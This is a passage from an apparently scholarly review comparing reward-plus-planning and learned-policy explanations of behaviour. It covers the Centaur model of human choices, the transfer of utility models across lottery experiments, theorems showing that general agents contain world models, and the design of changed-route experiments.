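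Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and trained small additional matrices, which amount to 0.15 per cent of its parameters. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict key presses rather than the text around them.

Centaur is a rich policy model that gives a probability for each option, based on the instructions and the participant's history. Like the networks trained on the two-step task, it adapts without changing its weights.

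Binz and colleagues score each model by its average negative log-likelihood per choice, so lower scores are better. With two options, random guessing scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Before each prediction, Centaur is given what the participant did on all earlier trials.

| Test | Closest experiments in training | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
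| New participants | The same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Varies |
| Two-step task with a new story | Two-step task with the usual story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three slot machines | Two slot machines, or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | None | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | 1.61, with five answers |

The cognitive models are specialised models from the psychology literature. For the two-step task, Binz and colleagues used the standard model, which mixes planned and model-free values and assumes that people want treasure throughout. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model.

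### How new the experiments were

The new story for the two-step task replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The task itself stayed the same, so any rule that predicted choices between spaceships would also predict choices between carpets. The change tests whether Centaur depends on particular words, but not whether it can predict people when their actions have new consequences.

The game with three slot machines is further from the training data, but Psych-101 includes games with two machines and games with more than three, so Centaur had to interpolate between tasks it was trained on.

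Only the logical reasoning test came from a new domain. Its questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Llama did worse still, perhaps because it gave high probability to correct answers that many people missed. Fine-tuning may have helped here mainly by making the predictions less confident, so the improvement is weak evidence that Centaur can predict people in a new domain.

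Llama's original training data, which was huge, can also cover an experiment that is missing from Psych-101. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments in Psych-101 and found none. But Llama could have learned the usual results of a task from descriptions of them, without memorising any transcripts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that assessing a fine-tuned model fairly requires carefully examining its training data.

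Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model to the most similar experiment in the training data and kept those settings for the new experiments. For example, the model for a game with three slot machines used settings fitted to a game with two. This is a reasonable test of transfer, since Centaur's weights were fixed too. However, it can't show whether a cognitive model failed because its account of behaviour was wrong or because its settings came from a different game. The score of 0.98 is close to random guessing, so it would be useful to know how well the same model does after refitting.

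### What earlier choices reveal

The cognitive models also used the same parameters for every participant, while Centaur could adjust its predictions using each participant's earlier choices. Those choices can help a model predict later ones even if it doesn't understand the task.

Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Half of them prefer the left one and half the right, and everyone picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time. A model that treats everyone alike and ignores their earlier choices gives each machine a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.69. A model that uses those choices can soon identify each person's favourite, and then scores about 0.50. This improvement of 0.19 requires no information about what the machines pay, yet it is larger than Centaur's average lead of 0.13 over the cognitive models.

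*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt left out the task information, but on other tasks it did worse than them when the prompt left out the history of choices.

Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports this. In two experiments, one on gambles and the other on choices between money now and money later, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the participant's other choices. Its performance fell to roughly that of the specialised models. This is still impressive for a single general model, but it means that Centaur's lead in those two experiments came from seeing the participant's other choices.

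Habits are part of people's behaviour, so it is legitimate for a model to use them in predicting choices. But if a model predicts better than a reward model because it uses habits, that isn't evidence against a fixed reward explaining how a person responds to a new environment. For a fair comparison, the reward model would need to be fitted to each participant's earlier choices and include a tendency to repeat them.

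One of Binz and colleagues' analyses comes close to this. In an experiment by other researchers, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than a simple rule did, then used them to write a better formula, with parameters fitted to each participant. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. The formula is a weighted average of two strategies: counting the good ratings, and relying mostly on the best expert. Each strategy scores a product by a weighted sum of its ratings, so their average is a weighted sum too. In other words, a simple utility function with noisy choice did as well as Centaur. (The researchers had seen some of these choices when they wrote the formula, so this is a good fit rather than a successful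 prediction.)

### Changing the instructions

A new instruction can change a person's behaviour from the first choice, but a model that predicts from past choices alone can't account for the change until it appears in those choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all.

*New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how Liu and Ding altered the prompts. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of what happened on each trial. Another removed both and left only the participant's key presses. A third replaced the task with the instruction "Please choose option A". According to *This AI knew answers but didn't understand questions*, a news report on the study, Centaur didn't consistently choose option A and kept giving the answers that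 had been correct in the original task. Liu and Ding suggest that it had overfitted its training data.

The third result is less damaging to Centaur if the prompts still contained choices that broke the new instruction. Someone who had already ignored "Please choose option A" 20 times would probably ignore it again, so a good predictor should rely on the history. A cleaner test would use the first choice of a session, before there is any history. It would also compare Centaur with people who had received the same altered instructions, because Centaur is meant to predict people's choices rather than obey instructions.

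If Centaur does neglect instructions, its predictions should be least accurate just after a change that participants have only read about. It would keep predicting the old behaviour until the transcript showed the new behaviour. The successor representation fails in roughly the same way after a route changes.

### Letting Centaur make the choices

Showing Centaur the real history before each prediction prevents its errors from building up. If it wrongly predicts that a participant will switch machines, the next prompt still contains the participant's real choice. An experiment that nobody has run has no such record, so Centaur has to generate the first choice, add it to the transcript and continue from there.

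Binz and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in three tasks. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, and both did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. In the two-step task, some simulated participants looked like planners, some looked model-free and others mixed the two, and the same range appears among people. In the third task, participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about people but only 35 per cent about the artificial agent, which matches the pattern in the human study.

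Centaur did less well in other tests. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also fed Centaur's own choices back to it and compared the results with human data. The title compares Centaur unfavorably with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, mentions critics' complaints that Centaur recalled far too many digits and responded at superhuman speed.

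These failures are consistent with Binz and colleagues' good scores. A person whose memory holds seven digits may type the first seven correctly, and a model that predicts the correct digits will score well on those key presses. The same model will still be a poor simulation of someone trying to remember 20 digits.

Researchers who use Centaur as a simulator accept that they need to check it against people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from such models as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but calls for continual calibration against human data that the model hasn't seen. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) runs each of 50 experiments on 25 simulated participants, then tests the resulting theories on ten human experiments. This seems a sensible way to use Centaur, because a theory built on its mistakes should fail when tested on real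 people.

### Utility as a reward

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that machine-learning algorithms can also beat classic economic models in areas from bargaining to choice under uncertainty. In most of the comparisons for risky choices, however, the models were trained and tested on data from the same source. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Liang co-authored, examines what happens when the source changes.

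The experiments used lotteries that pay a prize of z₁ with probability *p* and z₂ otherwise. In each experiment, participants reported a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery.

A utility function assigns a number to how much a person values each amount of money, so it serves as a reward function. A lottery is like a one-step environment whose dynamics are the lottery's probabilities. Once a modeller has inferred the utility function from some lotteries, using it to value a new lottery is a simple form of replanning.

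Expected utility theory predicts a certainty equivalent of

v⁻¹(p v(z₁) + (1 − p) v(z₂)),

where *v* is the utility function and v⁻¹ turns utility back into money. Andrews and colleagues used a standard form of *v* with one adjustable number, η, which measures how strongly a person avoids risk.

Prospect theory replaces the probability *p* with a decision weight

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ),

where δ and γ are adjustable. People may, for example, treat a 1 per cent chance as if it were larger. Two more numbers describe the value of gains and losses. In terms of planning, prospect theory combines a fixed reward with a systematic distortion of the dynamics.

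Andrews and colleagues compared these models with two general-purpose algorithms. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression bases its prediction on similar lotteries in the training data. Both predict the reported value directly from the lottery, without a utility function, so they stand in for a copied policy in this comparison.

This example is adapted from Andrews and colleagues. Suppose people say that an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 3. A decision tree trained on this lottery alone predicts 3 for every lottery. Expected utility fits the same answer with an η of about 0.42. (They print 0.64, but their formula gives 0.42.) For a lottery that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, the tree still predicts 3, although the lottery can't pay less than 10. Expected utility predicts 10.87, close to the 11 that people report in the example.

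### Measuring what a model loses in transfer

The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Andrews and colleagues call each group's data a domain. They fitted every model in one domain, tested it in another, and repeated this for all 1,892 ordered pairs. They measured the result in three ways:

- **Raw transfer error** is the model's average error in the new domain.
- **Transfer deterioration** divides that error by the error of the same model after fitting it to the new domain.
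- **Transfer shortfall** divides it by the error of whichever model fits the new domain best.

Suppose a model has an error of 6 dollars in the new domain, refitting would reduce this to 4, and the best model has an error of 3. The deterioration is then 1.5 and the shortfall is 2.

A model can score well on deterioration by being equally bad everywhere. For example, a model with no adjustable parameters would always score exactly 1. The shortfall is more informative because it also counts errors that refitting wouldn't remove.

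The table's second column compares errors within a domain, averaged over the 44 domains. The other columns give the 5th-to-95th percentile range of the transfer results. The prospect theory figures are for the version with all four adjustable numbers.

| Model | Error within a domain (random forest = 1) | Raw transfer error, in dollars | Transfer deterioration | Transfer shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
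| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

Within a domain, each algorithm beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. In new domains, the algorithms' errors were sometimes about twice as large as the largest errors of the economic models. The random forest still predicted better than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, but it was rarely much better and sometimes far worse, with an error up to 32.8 times as large.

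Andrews and colleagues prove that each of these ranges will contain the result for a new domain with a probability of at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86 per cent. The proof assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the 44. An experimenter who designs lotteries to separate two models breaks that assumption. Andrews and colleagues therefore also weighted the 44 domains unevenly, and prospect theory's worst-case limit stayed below the random forest's however uneven the weights were. But reweighting can't account for a kind of lottery that none of the 44 domains contains.

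### New people or new lotteries

Moving to a new domain can change the people, the lotteries or both. One of the 14 papers used almost the same 28 lotteries in 30 countries, which made it possible to separate these changes. Andrews and colleagues fitted the algorithms and the economic models in one country and tested them in another, and the two kinds of model had nearly the same raw errors. An algorithm can do well in this test by memorising a value for each lottery.

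They then combined the countries and split the data by lottery instead, so that a model fitted to one lottery had to predict the values of other lotteries. Now the economic models did much better. This is not surprising with a single training lottery, because a random forest trained on one lottery has to predict the same value for all of them. The economic models also did better with three or five training lotteries, which is better evidence, although five is still very few for a general-purpose algorithm.

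These 30 countries also supply 870 of the 1,892 pairs in the main comparison. Almost half of the transfers therefore involved few, if any, new lotteries, so the main results may understate how badly the algorithms do on new ones.

The algorithms failed most when they were trained on one of three domains in which all the lotteries offered the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. After this training, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training domains. The failures were larger because training data with only one pair of prizes contains no information about how value depends on the prizes, while the utility models have a built-in assumption about this.

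Prospect theory seems to have done better because it sensibly extends the patterns in people's values for lotteries to new prizes and probabilities. Andrews and colleagues reject the idea that the utility models did better only because they are too simple to overfit, since the algorithms would then have done badly across countries too. Prospect theory is also very flexible, with four numbers that let it fit most patterns of values for lotteries with two prizes.

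The competing algorithms could have been stronger, however. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest one in that data. Kernel regression used a default setting under which a training lottery has almost no influence on the prediction for a lottery whose prize differs by 5 dollars. Unless the researchers rescaled the prizes first, its predictions would fall to about zero for lotteries unlike those in training. These results are good evidence against using such algorithms on lotteries unlike their training data, but weaker evidence against policy models in general. Wu (2026), another of the co-authors, calls the evidence "suggestive" in a doctoral thesis.

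### Broad data and built-in structure

Centaur learned from 160 experiments, while the algorithms in the main lottery comparison learned from one domain at a time. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three domains instead, the random forest's results varied much less and its disadvantage shrank. The two projects' results may therefore be consistent. A policy model with narrow training needs a utility function to handle new cases, but broader training may include enough similar cases for it to do without one.

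A model can also get that help from artificial data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that learned first from data generated by an economic model and then from real data. It predicted the prices of financial options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. A network trained this way could predict people's choices between new lotteries as a utility model does, but without storing an explicit utility function. Its success would then depend partly on the theory that generated its first training data.

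To test whether a model's success comes from broad training data or built-in structure, researchers could train a language model and a utility model on the same large set of lotteries, with all prizes below 20 dollars, and test them on prizes between 50 and 100 dollars. During the test, either both models should be able to adjust to the participant's other answers, or neither should have access to them. If the language model predicted choices about the larger prizes as well as the utility model did, success on those prizes would not be evidence for a stored utility function. Researchers could then repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 training lotteries to see whether the utility model needs less data.

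They should also report the equivalent of transfer deterioration for Centaur and its competitors. A cognitive model that improved greatly after refitting would have the right structure but the wrong settings for the new experiment. If its predictions were still close to random guessing after refitting, the problem would more likely be its account of behaviour.

Another limit is that, in the main lottery comparison, the researchers inferred utility from one group and used it to predict another group's answers. Success there shows that the groups value money similarly, but not that any one person has a fixed utility function. The split by lottery tests for a fixed reward more directly, because the same people valued the old and the new lotteries. Even there, Andrews and colleagues fitted one function to everyone's answers together.

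### Choices with later consequences

Neither project tested how people respond when a familiar series of actions starts to lead somewhere else. A lottery ends after one draw, and participants learn its probabilities from the description. The task with three slot machines involves many choices, but no choice changes which options are available next. Psych-101 also contains only experiments that researchers could express in text, which leaves out much of what people and animals do in real mazes.

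The closest test was one of six further experiments that Binz and colleagues kept out of the training data. Participants had to make a long series of decisions, the kind of task where planning matters most. Fine-tuning on a broad range of human choices clearly improved Llama's predictions in the other five experiments, but in this one the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The test used only a few thousand choices, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

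The changed-route experiment of Momennejad and colleagues would be a good next test if Centaur's training data didn't include it. Centaur would receive a transcript in which a participant learns two sequences and then sees their endings swapped. Researchers would compare its prediction of the participant's next preference with the predictions of a planner whose reward is money and of a successor representation. They should score that choice separately, because in a session of 200 choices it would count for only half a per cent of the average score.

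## What a policy that reaches many goals must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy can reach enough different goals, its choices determine the dynamics of its environment to within a calculable error. Such a policy has more in common with a planner than the earlier sections suggested. They treated the two as different models because a goal-conditioned policy stores action probabilities and a planner stores the environment's dynamics. The proof doesn't show that the policy has a fixed reward of its own, because the policy receives each goal from outside.

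### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and no reward function. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change.

A simple goal is a set of states for the agent to reach or actions for it to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and a compound goal can consist of several alternative sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

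The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never chooses at random. Richens and colleagues measure its competence by a failure rate δ, relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The agent must meet this bound for every goal up to depth *n*. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

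### Where the choice switches

Suppose the left door now leads to the food room with a probability of 0.7 and to the empty room otherwise, and a robot can walk back and try again. An experimenter who sees only the robot's choices wants to find this probability, so the experimenter gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Flash a red light, then go through the left door ten times and find food at most *k* times.
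- Flash a blue light, then go through the left door ten times and find food more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often it finds food. The best it can do is pick the more likely alternative, and the colour of its light shows which one it picked.

| *k* | Chance of food at most *k* times | Chance of food more than *k* times | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
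| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

As the experimenter raises *k*, the robot switches from blue to red at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten trips gives an estimate of 0.7. (It is exactly right only by luck, because any probability between 0.645 and 0.741 would produce a switch at the same point.)

A less competent robot may switch somewhere else. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can pick an alternative even if it is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It couldn't switch at 5 or 9, because it would then have to pick an alternative with a chance of 0.15 over one with a chance of 0.85.

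If *p* is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the general bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten trips make a goal of depth 21, because the light counts as one simple goal and each trip adds two. The bound for a perfect robot is then 0.145, and with 1,000 trips it would be a tenth of that.

Goal depth can also make up for a high failure rate. A robot with a failure rate of 0.99, which need only succeed 1 per cent as often as the best policy, gets the same bound as a perfect robot if it can handle goals with 100 times as many trips. For agents close to perfect, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, with one part proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

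The policy may still miss rare events. If the left door led to food once in 1,000 trips, a perfect robot with goals of 100 trips would have an error bound of 0.003 on that probability, three times the probability.

### Agents that need only the next step

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could recover transition probabilities from such agents' choices. An agent that has to be in the food room at the next step needs to know only which door is more likely to lead there. It would choose the left door whether the left and right doors led there with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.02 and 0.01. Even if it made the best choice for every possible set of next states, we couldn't use its choices to bound any single transition probability.

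The gem game was a task of this kind, since each trial ended after one choice. An animal that can fetch either food or water on cue is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and finding each one with goals of 100 trips takes about 100 goals, so the agent must handle about 200,000 goals competently.

### The experiment

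Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on an environment of this size, with random transitions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of their settings.

| Random steps in training | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
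| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped most when the agents had more experience, but increasing the depth beyond 50 added little. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03.

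Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on δ. The method still worked, because the agents did well on average.

However, these agents were planners that estimated the transition probabilities from their training steps and used them to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model the experimenters built in, but not that a policy trained without a model acquires one. The obvious next test is to apply the same method to a policy trained by relabelling its own trajectories.

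### Policies that choose at random or fail at some goals

Real agents often choose partly at random, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents when their failure rate is below one half.

The limit of one half matters. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose its light and then makes its ten trips. One of the two alternatives must come true, so the robot picks the right one half of the time. Even the best policy can succeed at most every time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above one half, although its choice of light contains no information about the door.

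Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternative sequences. By comparison, the robot's goal, written out in full, lists all 1,024 orders in which ten trips could produce food or no food.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the condition on every goal with a condition on the average. This is much more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee. The bound on the average error can't fall below the average failure rate, however deep the goals are, whereas under the original condition deeper goals can make the error as small as one likes.

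Most transition probabilities are tiny, so even a small error bound can be uninformative. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and guessing 0 for every transition would give an average error of 0.05. If an agent's average failure rate is 5 per cent, the bound therefore guarantees no more accuracy than that guess. With 1,000 states, the failure rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent for the guarantee to be better than guessing 0. The agent may well know more than the bound guarantees, as the planners in the experiment did.

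If the robot can't see everything that matters, two environments with different hidden dynamics can look the same to it, and no choice of goals will distinguish them. For this setting, Nayebi proves that a competent agent's memory must distinguish any histories that predict clearly different outcomes, provided the goals test for the difference. Cifuentes reports a version of the original theorem for partially observable environments, though Nayebi points out that it assumes fully observed goals.

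### What happens to the contrast between policies and models

Zhu (2026) goes further in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* and treats policies and dynamics models as two parts of one joint distribution over actions and observations. A policy gives the probability of an action in a situation, and a dynamics model gives the probability of the observation that follows. On this view, one can regard a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

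A joint distribution over actions and outcomes contains both the policy and the dynamics, but a simple policy alone doesn't determine the dynamics. For example, the policy copied from the animal at the two doors chooses the left door with probability 0.95, which is compatible with anything behind that door. The dynamics can be inferred from a policy's choices only if the policy responds correctly to many goals that take several steps to reach.

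In the terms of the earlier table of models, a good enough goal-conditioned policy contains the same information about its environment as a planner without a fixed reward. Its responses to all the goals are enough to work out the dynamics and plan with them. Calling such a policy a "mere policy", in contrast to a model plus a goal, is therefore no longer informative.

The policy may still store that information in a very different form. For example, you could work out a road map from a book that listed the best first turn for every possible journey, including journeys with elaborate conditions, even if the book contained no map. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

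When a road closes, the book needs a correction for every journey that used it, while a map needs only one. The theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change, so a policy can meet all its conditions and still fail a changed-route test like the one Momennejad and colleagues gave people. Such tests can therefore still distinguish a planner from a policy that has encoded the old dynamics.

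### Why the theorem doesn't reveal a reward

Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from the dynamics and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the dynamics. Their method infers the dynamics from the policy and the goal.

Someone who has only an agent's behaviour can't infer its goal or its beliefs, because each method needs two of the three to find the third. For example, an animal that walks through the left door may want food and expect to find it there, or it may want an empty room and expect that room to be empty.

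The method is still useful for studying animals, which may be wrong about their environment. If the robot is competent by the standards of its own model, even a mistaken one, the switching point gives the probability in that model instead of the true probability, with the same error bound. An experimenter who could do this with an animal would know which dynamics to use when replanning with an inferred reward. It would be hard to offer a rat a choice between "at most seven" and "more than seven", but people could be asked to bet.

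To show that an agent has a fixed reward, one would still have to show that its goal stays the same when nobody supplies it. The theorem can't show this, because the agent it describes pursues whatever goal the experimenter gives it.

### One fixed reward in many environments

An earlier theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is closer to the usual test of an inferred reward because it keeps the agent's utility function fixed and changes the environment. The agent makes a single decision, such as a doctor's judgement of how much risk a patient faces. The doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. The experimenter tells the agent what has changed, but the agent can't practise in the new environment.

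If the agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the causal relations between all the variables that affect its utility, including those it can't observe. In the proof, the experimenter again looks for a switch, this time by mixing two changes at random and finding the proportion at which the agent's decision flips. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

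The conditions are strict. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its best decision has to depend on the environment. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. The agent's decision also can't affect the environment, which rules out mazes and the two doors. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction.

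A robot needs to know more to cope with a new environment than to reach new goals in an old one. Suppose a lamp in the food room is on whenever there is food. To reach the food in an unchanged environment, the robot needs to know only that the lamp and the food go together. If the experimenter switches the lamp on by hand, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp brings the food or the food triggers the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy can be perfect at every goal without this knowledge.

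The experiments with small artificial environments did not include a policy that takes a description of the changed environment as an input. The theorem bears on this kind of policy. If such a policy were nearly optimal for one fixed reward in every changed environment, it would have encoded the dynamics that a planner needs. Replanning with that reward would then predict the policy's choices wherever one option was clearly better. The policy would store no reward, but the fixed reward would still describe it correctly, so no environment of this kind would do much to distinguish the two hypotheses.

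### Predicting an agent from what it did before

In practice, a scientist has seen the agent in only a few environments and doesn't know how well it will cope with others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what the scientist can predict in this situation. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment, and that the scientist can see the utility the agent gets.

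Even then, the observer may be unable to predict a single choice. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment B, but only half recover with treatment A. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives everyone that blood pressure.

The observer can't tell whether the system will choose B, because the other 60 per cent of patients have never had this blood pressure and there is no evidence about what the system's model predicts for them. Among the patients with evidence, B leads by 20 percentage points of the whole population. The rest could add or subtract up to 60 points, so everything the observer has seen is consistent with a model in which B is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

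The observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is larger than the share of patients without evidence. If 80 per cent of patients already had the blood pressure and B led by 40 points, the remaining 20 per cent couldn't put A ahead. Seeing the agent in several environments also narrows the range, if the experimenter has changed some of the same variables in them.

If the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. Uncertainty about the reward widens the range too. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the observer's at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers. B could then be anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better.

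Bellot and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Richens and Everitt because they assume less about the agent. Richens and Everitt assume it does well after every change to its environment. Such an agent must have the right causal model, so an observer with the same model can predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the agent does well in the original environment, so its model could be wrong about everything that never happened there. An observer who knows the agent's reward can then still predict the wrong choice, as in the example of the rooms swapped overnight.

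## What made a test environment able to tell the models apart

Experimenters can't find out everything an animal or a person believes about an environment, but they can choose the test environment. The table compares the choices researchers made in the experiments described so far. The last column lists a strong rival model that they left out or could not rule out.

| Test | What changed | What each model received | Did the predictions differ? | Rival left standing |
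| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small artificial environments | Dynamics | Rewards: the full new dynamics. Copied policies: nothing | Yes | Policy that receives the new dynamics |
| Disabled ant | Body | Rewards: practice in the new body. Copied policy: nothing | Yes | Policy trained on many injuries |
| Swapped sequences | Payoff or route | The same new endings | Only for changed routes | Planner that forgets the new order |
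| Maze with moving gaps | Route | The path the subject had taken | Slightly | Successor representation with replay |
| Gem game | Prices | The new prices | Yes, but over small payoffs | Planner with patchy knowledge of two cities |
| Two-step task | Which options pay | The same past trials | Yes for simple habits, barely for a latent-state rule | Latent-state rule |
| Instructions in new houses | Layout and task | Reward: a full map. Policy: the current view | Yes | Policy with a map |
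| New psychology experiments | Story, number of options or subject matter | Centaur: each person's earlier choices. Cognitive models: one group's settings for everyone | Yes | Reward model fitted to each person |
| New lotteries | Prizes and probabilities | The same description | Yes | Policy trained on many kinds of lottery |

In the artificial environments, the ant test and the houses, the models' results differed greatly, but the models had also received very different information. In the maze, the gem game and the two-step task, the models had the same information, but the strongest competing models made similar predictions or disagreed only over small payoffs. The changed-route test came closest to avoiding both problems, because participants and models saw the same new endings, and the planner and the successor representation predicted opposite preferences.

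### Choosing rivals and a change they haven't met

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) advises researchers to choose competing models that could plausibly explain the behaviour, and to put as much effort into fitting them as their favourite. In the two-door environment, the copied policy is easy to beat, but the policy trained on many layouts is harder to beat because swapping the rooms only gives it another layout similar to those it was trained on.

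To separate this policy from an inferred reward, the experimenter needs a change that was not in the policy's training. Suppose each door led straight to the room behind it in every training layout. The experimenter then crosses the corridors behind the doors while the animal watches, so that the left door leads to the right-hand room and the right door to the left-hand room. An agent that replans with a reward for food takes whichever door now leads to the food. The policy has learned to take the door on the same side as the food, so it picks the wrong one.

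The table shows the door each model predicts when the food starts in the left room. The last row is for an animal that switches doors whenever it sees the experimenter move something.

| Model | Rooms swapped | Corridors crossed | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred reward with replanning | Right | Right | Left |
| Copied policy, or carried-over successor representation | Left | Left | Left |
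| Policy trained on many layouts with straight corridors | Right | Left | Right |
| Switching after any change | Right | Right | Right |

Crossing the corridors separates the reward from every other model except switching, and making both changes separates it from switching too. The experimenter should use new animals for each test, because even one encounter with crossed corridors trains an animal on them a little.

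The change must also stay within what the reward covers. If the experimenter replaced the food with a fruit the animal had never seen, the inferred reward would have no value for that fruit, so a wrong guess about it wouldn't show whether the animal replans.

### The same information for every model

An inferred reward can't predict anything in a new environment without that environment's dynamics, so the models compared with it should get the same information in a form they can use. In Bobrin and Zisman's mazes, for example, a label for each environment didn't help a policy in a new maze, but a short stretch of experience helped it a great deal.

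Each model should receive the same information the subject had. If the animal watched the corridors being crossed, every model should receive the crossed layout, but not if the experimenter crossed them overnight. In the overnight case, every model predicts the left door on the first trial, so the experimenter needs some check that the subject noticed the change.

The same rule applies to information about the subject, such as the earlier choices that gave Centaur an advantage.

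When experimenters can't give every model the same information, they can still vary what each one gets. They could run every model with no information about the change, then with only what the subject can see, and then with a full map. If the inferred reward does better only when it has the map and the policy model doesn't, its advantage comes from the map.

### How much evidence one choice gives

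Suppose model A is correct and gives option *i* a probability of pᵢ, while model B gives it qᵢ. The expected evidence from one trial is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is the average increase in the logarithm of the odds of A over B. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

This measure shows how much evidence an experimenter loses by waiting. On the first trial after the rooms are swapped, a planner goes right with probability 0.95 and the carried-over successor representation with probability 0.05, so the trial yields 2.65 nats. If the animal goes right and the successor representation moves halfway towards what the animal found, the successor representation's probability of going right rises to 0.19. The second trial then yields 1.40 nats, and after another trip to the right, the third yields 0.89.

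When the predictions are close together, even the first trial is weak. If two models give an option probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a trial yields

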